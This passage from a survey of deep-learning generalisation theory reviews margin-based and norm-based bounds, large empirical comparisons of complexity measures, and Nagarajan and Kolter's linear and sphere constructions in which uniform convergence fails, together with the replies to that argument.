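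They attribute this to a term in the bound, the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This term does not change during training, but for a wide network it can be so large that the bound no longer limits the test error, however large the margins are. That agrees with the result of Golowich and colleagues that spectral norms alone leave a dependence on width. The prediction also depends on how the Lipschitz constant is estimated. A quick estimate from sums of absolute weights gave values from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, where a more accurate method gave about 10³. With the more accurate estimate, the prediction worked for a wider range of networks but still failed for large enough ones.

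A more successful approach uses margins at several layers. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different widths, regularisation and data augmentation, some of them on partly corrupted labels. The gap between training and test accuracy ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points. At the input and three hidden layers, they approximated each example's distance to the decision boundary by dividing the difference between the two relevant scores by the length of that difference's gradient. They then divided this distance by the spread of the activations at that layer, so that the margins do not depend on the scale of the activations.

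Five statistics from each of four layers, such as the median and the quartiles, gave 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on their logarithms explained 94% of the variance in the generalisation gap, after adjustment for the number of predictors, compared with 73% for five statistics of the spectrally normalised output margins. On networks left out of the fit, the two regressions explained 90% and 70%. For 32-layer residual networks, the multi-layer regression explained 87% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100.

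So even the output margins help predict the gap. However, the regression is fitted to networks whose test errors are already known, so it can forecast the gap for similar networks but can't guarantee it. Some of the variation in the gap also came from strong weight decay that lowered the training accuracy. In a smaller experiment, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) varied only the scale of the initial weights across 100 convolutional networks and found that the area under the curve of sorted normalised margins predicted which networks had lower test errors.

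### Tests on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They pointed out that varying the share of random labels changes the dataset artificially, so conclusions from such experiments may not carry over to typical networks. They instead varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), with three values for each. Training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination gave 2,187 networks, and repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same cross-entropy loss, because even small differences in training loss can predict the gap between training and test error.

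The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between several measures and the generalisation gap. A good complexity measure should have a correlation near 1. The second column of numbers gives the average correlation when only one setting changes at a time, and the third gives the correlation when only depth changes.

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
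| Spectral measure | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| 1/margin (10th percentile) | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Best sharpness measure shown | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The spectral measure, modelled on the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked the networks in the wrong order more often than not, and its correlation with the generalization gap was negative for each of the seven settings. In this experiment, deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger spectral complexity, and more dropout tended to reduce the gap while increasing the norms. Measuring the weights from zero instead of from their initial values helped a little, but the correlation stayed negative.

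This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, so a network with a larger bound need not have a larger gap. But it undermines the use of spectral complexity to explain why one trained network generalises better than another. The 2017 comparisons were between datasets that differ greatly in difficulty, whereas these kept the data fixed and varied choices that practitioners actually make.

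A measure that does well on average can still fail completely in some settings, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, judged each measure by its worst case. They compared pairs of settings that differed in a single respect, such as depth 2 against depth 3, and trained ten networks with each setting. They counted how often each measure wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. Across 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. On average, path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures did well, and spectral measures did poorly.

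Most measures did correctly predict the effect of a larger training set, and norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. The effect of width was hard to predict with any of the measures, partly because width made little difference to the gap. Of 4,000 pairs of networks that differed in width, only 328 had gaps that differed by more than the measurement noise.

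Dziugaite and colleagues also use linear classifiers to show why a valid bound can be a poor causal explanation. A small norm gives a good guarantee, but rescaling the weights after training changes the norm without changing any prediction. The norm is informative only because of how the training algorithm sets it, so it may not be informative under a different algorithm.

The path norm did best among the norms in the table, but recent measurements suggest that its connection to the test error is fragile. This norm adds up the products of the weights along all routes through the network. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with sample sizes n from 100 to 50,000. With stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell as n grew. With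 the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 10⁻¹ and both rose and fell. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and then fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely changed between the three setups, and dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the mismatch.

Some of this sensitivity comes from normalisation layers, which rescale the activations inside a network. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant changes neither the scores nor the margins, so a measure that uses the raw weights can grow without limit while the network computes the same function. Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training on a matched schedule in which the learning rate increases exponentially and the norms grow. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying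 the rescaling factors into the weights before computing the spectral norms.

Normalising correctly may not be enough. In a wider comparison, Zhang and Louis found that spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures also varied a great deal between networks with nearly equal test errors. One of the PAC-Bayes measures was less sensitive to the optimiser but hardly distinguished MNIST from CIFAR-10. The measure that best tracked the dataset and the sample size uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It does not depend on the trained weights, so it cannot explain differences between optimisers.

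### Whether training enlarges the normalised margin

Margin bounds would explain more if ordinary training tended to produce large normalised margins. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this happens for linear classifiers when the data are linearly separable. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin for its weight norm, while the weights grow in proportion to ln t after t steps. Training only the last layer of a deep network is the same kind of problem if the outputs of the layers before it are linearly separable.

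Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to all layers at once in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its scores by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. The normalised margin here is the smallest training margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights and ‖θ‖ is its Euclidean length.

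Their theorem applies to losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy, and to gradient descent with sufficiently small steps or its continuous-time limit. Once the total training loss is low enough to ensure that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the weights grow to infinity. Every limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the weight norm ‖θ‖ while keeping all training margins at least 1.

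By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product P_F of the Frobenius norms is at most ‖θ‖^L/L^{L/2}. The smallest margin divided by P_F is therefore at least L^{L/2} times Lyu and Li's normalised margin. The peeling bound depends on this ratio, and an increase in their margin raises the lower limit on it.

But the theorem does not determine how large the margin becomes. The first-order conditions can hold at points that do not maximise the margin, even locally. The theorem also covers networks that have fitted random labels. Their normalised margins grow too, although their test error is no better than chance. A guarantee of low test error would need the final margin to be large compared with the complexity, and whether it is depends on the data.

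Practical training often breaks the conditions as well. Bias terms, skip connections and normalisation layers can destroy homogeneity, and the theorem does not cover Adam. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, after the network had fitted all the training data, the ratio of path norm to margin fell slowly with stochastic gradient descent and momentum but rose with Adam at the same learning rate. A rising ratio means that the margin is shrinking relative to the norm.

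### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound should at least fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds can rise instead. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. They stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that the margin level γ = 10 suited every sample size.

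The test error fell roughly as n^{−0.43}. But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^{0.4}, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth more than cancelled the factor 1/√n in the bounds, so the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues both grew at least as fast as n^{0.68}. With ten times as much training data, the test error would fall by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds would grow by a factor of at least 4.8.

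Changing the reference matrices does not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same initial weights on two independent samples and found that the distance between the trained weights also grew with n, so no single reference point can be close to all the trained networks. Raising γ did not remove the growth either, and the distance from the initial weights also grew under a squared-error loss.

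The effect depends on how one trains the network. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures, including many based on norms, fell as n increased. The exceptions were mostly small networks, such as those of depth 2 and width 8, for which the product of Frobenius norms sometimes grew.

One possible cause is that a network might have a simple decision boundary but unusually high scores close to its training examples, which would make its training margins much larger than its margins on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter found this only to a limited extent in deep networks, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also reports no strong evidence that it explains the failure. Nagarajan and Kolter concluded that the problem might lie with uniform convergence itself.

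### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

The usual reply to the random-label experiment is to restrict the class to networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the strongest form of this restriction. They fix the training algorithm and the data distribution, discard a set of unusual training samples with total probability at most δ, and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining samples. A uniform bound must still hold for each of these classifiers on each of these samples. They construct a problem in which the best such bound is almost 1, although every classifier in the class has a tiny test error.

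The classifier is linear, with two equally likely labels y = ±1. Each input has two parts. The first is the signal x₁ = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector with ‖u‖² = 1/n. The second part, x₂, consists of D independent normal variables with variance 32/D, which do not depend on the label. D is much larger than n. Starting from zero weights, a gradient step of size 1 on each example adds y·x to the weights, so after training

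w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = y₁x₂⁽¹⁾ + ⋯ + y_n x₂⁽ⁿ⁾,

where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the noise part of the i-th example.

The first part of the weights is exactly what the problem requires. It contributes 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the margin y·(w·x) of every example. The second part is a sum of noise vectors. On a new example, its contribution has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 32·√(n/D). On a training example, it contributes about 32, because the sum includes that example's own noise vector, whose squared length is close to 32.

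We build a second sample by reversing the sign of x₂ in every training example and keeping the labels. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the margins are as follows, to within about 1.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with reversed noise | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and is wrong on about one new example in 25,000. But it misclassifies every example in the reversed sample.

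The noise has a symmetric distribution, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original one. This makes it impossible to discard all the troublesome samples. Discarding a set with probability δ removes the original sample with probability at most δ, and the reversed one with probability at most δ as well. For δ ≤ ¼ and large enough D, there must be a training sample for which four things hold at once:

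- The sample is not among those discarded.
- Its reversed version is not discarded either.
- The classifier trained on it has a test error of at most ε.
- That classifier is wrong on the whole reversed sample.

The uniform bound must hold for this classifier on the reversed sample, where its average error is 1 and its test error is at most ε, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

The norm-based bound for linear classifiers fails in the same way. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about √32, and the training margins are about 36, so the complexity term 2B‖X‖/(γn) is about 1.9 for every n. The theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter shows that no more precise description of the weights can help. The bound is still nearly vacuous even if we fix w₁ at its learned value and allow only typical values of w₂.

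The result holds for the ramp loss at every margin level up to 1, where almost every new example also has zero loss, so unusually large training margins are not the reason.

On the reversed sample, the average error is much higher than the test error. This is harmless, because a guarantee only needs to rule out a test error much higher than the sample error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument does not apply to one-sided bounds, but the known techniques bound the gap in both directions. In the basic margin theorem, for example, reversing the sign of every function in a class does not change its Rademacher complexity, so the same complexity term also limits how far the training average can exceed the expected loss. If the term were small, the classifier could not be wrong on the whole reversed sample. Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly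 vacuous in this example.

The same effect appears in a network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions and lie on two spheres centred at the origin, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network has two layers, ReLU activations and 100,000 hidden units, and was trained on samples of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. The second sample is made by moving each training point to the other sphere along its own direction and reversing its label. This sample has the same distribution as the training sample, yet the trained network misclassified all of it. The decision boundary bends around each training point far enough to misclassify the nearest point on the other sphere, but a random new point is very unlikely to fall in one of these regions.

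Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that overparameterised networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny distortions near the training data. The distortions hardly affect the test error, but they make uniform convergence fail. The evidence for this beyond their examples is limited. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Uniform convergence does not fail for every overparameterised network, since Lei and Xie obtained bounds below 1 on the generalisation gap of very wide two-layer networks.

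### Replacing the classifier or the class

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They accept that the learned classifier f may not belong to any class with a good uniform bound, but they apply uniform convergence to a substitute g, which may be random. The test error of f splits into three parts:

test error of f = (training error of g) + (gap between test and training error of g) + (test error of f − test error of g).

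Uniform convergence handles the second part, and the third needs a separate argument about how f and g are related.

In the linear example, we can let g keep w₁ and replace w₂ with fresh noise from the same distribution. Since w₁ is the same for every training sample, g does not depend on the data, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between its training and test errors without uniform convergence. Both errors are about one in 25,000. The third part is zero on average over training samples, because a new test example is independent of both the noise collected from the training data and the fresh noise, which have the same distribution. Together these facts explain why f has a low test error.

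Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that dropping w₂ leaves a classifier with a good bound, but argued that such a bound does not explain the original classifier. The substitute closes this gap only because we know exactly how the training data enters w₂. To use the method on a trained deep network, we would have to separate the useful part of its weights from the noise, then show that the noise has little effect on test examples.

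Another reply is to let the class depend on both the algorithm and the sample, as in the Rademacher complexity bounds that Sarah Sachs and colleagues proposed in 2023. The symmetrisation proof suggests how this can work. Its random swaps between the training sample and the ghost sample can turn out in 2ⁿ ways, and each gives a possible training sample. To bound the average gap of one algorithm, it is enough to consider the classifiers it produces from these 2ⁿ samples. The expected gap is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of this much smaller class.

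The linear example is no longer a problem, because the reversed sample is not one of the 2ⁿ samples. A classifier in the class misclassifies a point it did not train on only if the noise contributes −4 or less. When D is much larger than n, the 2n noise vectors are so close to perpendicular that, for any choice of training examples, this happens on at most a fraction of order n/D of the points. The Rademacher complexity of the 0-1 loss on this class is then also small, at most of order n/D. For a real network, however, the class is hard to describe. Computing it directly would mean training the network 2ⁿ times, so a usable bound requires a theorem about what the training algorithm does.

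*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmically adjusted Rademacher complexity for a single training step. With the weights held fixed, it measures how strongly the random error in the gradient can line up with any update that an optimiser could make from the next batch of examples. Twice this complexity bounds the expected size of the worst such error. Under a smoothness condition, this gives a lower limit on how much the update reduces the expected loss. Rana and colleagues used estimates of the complexity to switch between stochastic gradient descent and Adam while adapting a 70-billion-parameter language model to new data, and after 100 updates the loss was lower than with either optimiser alone. The result does not bound the gap between the training and test error of the final network, because the complexity covers the possible updates at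 one step, not the networks that training can reach.
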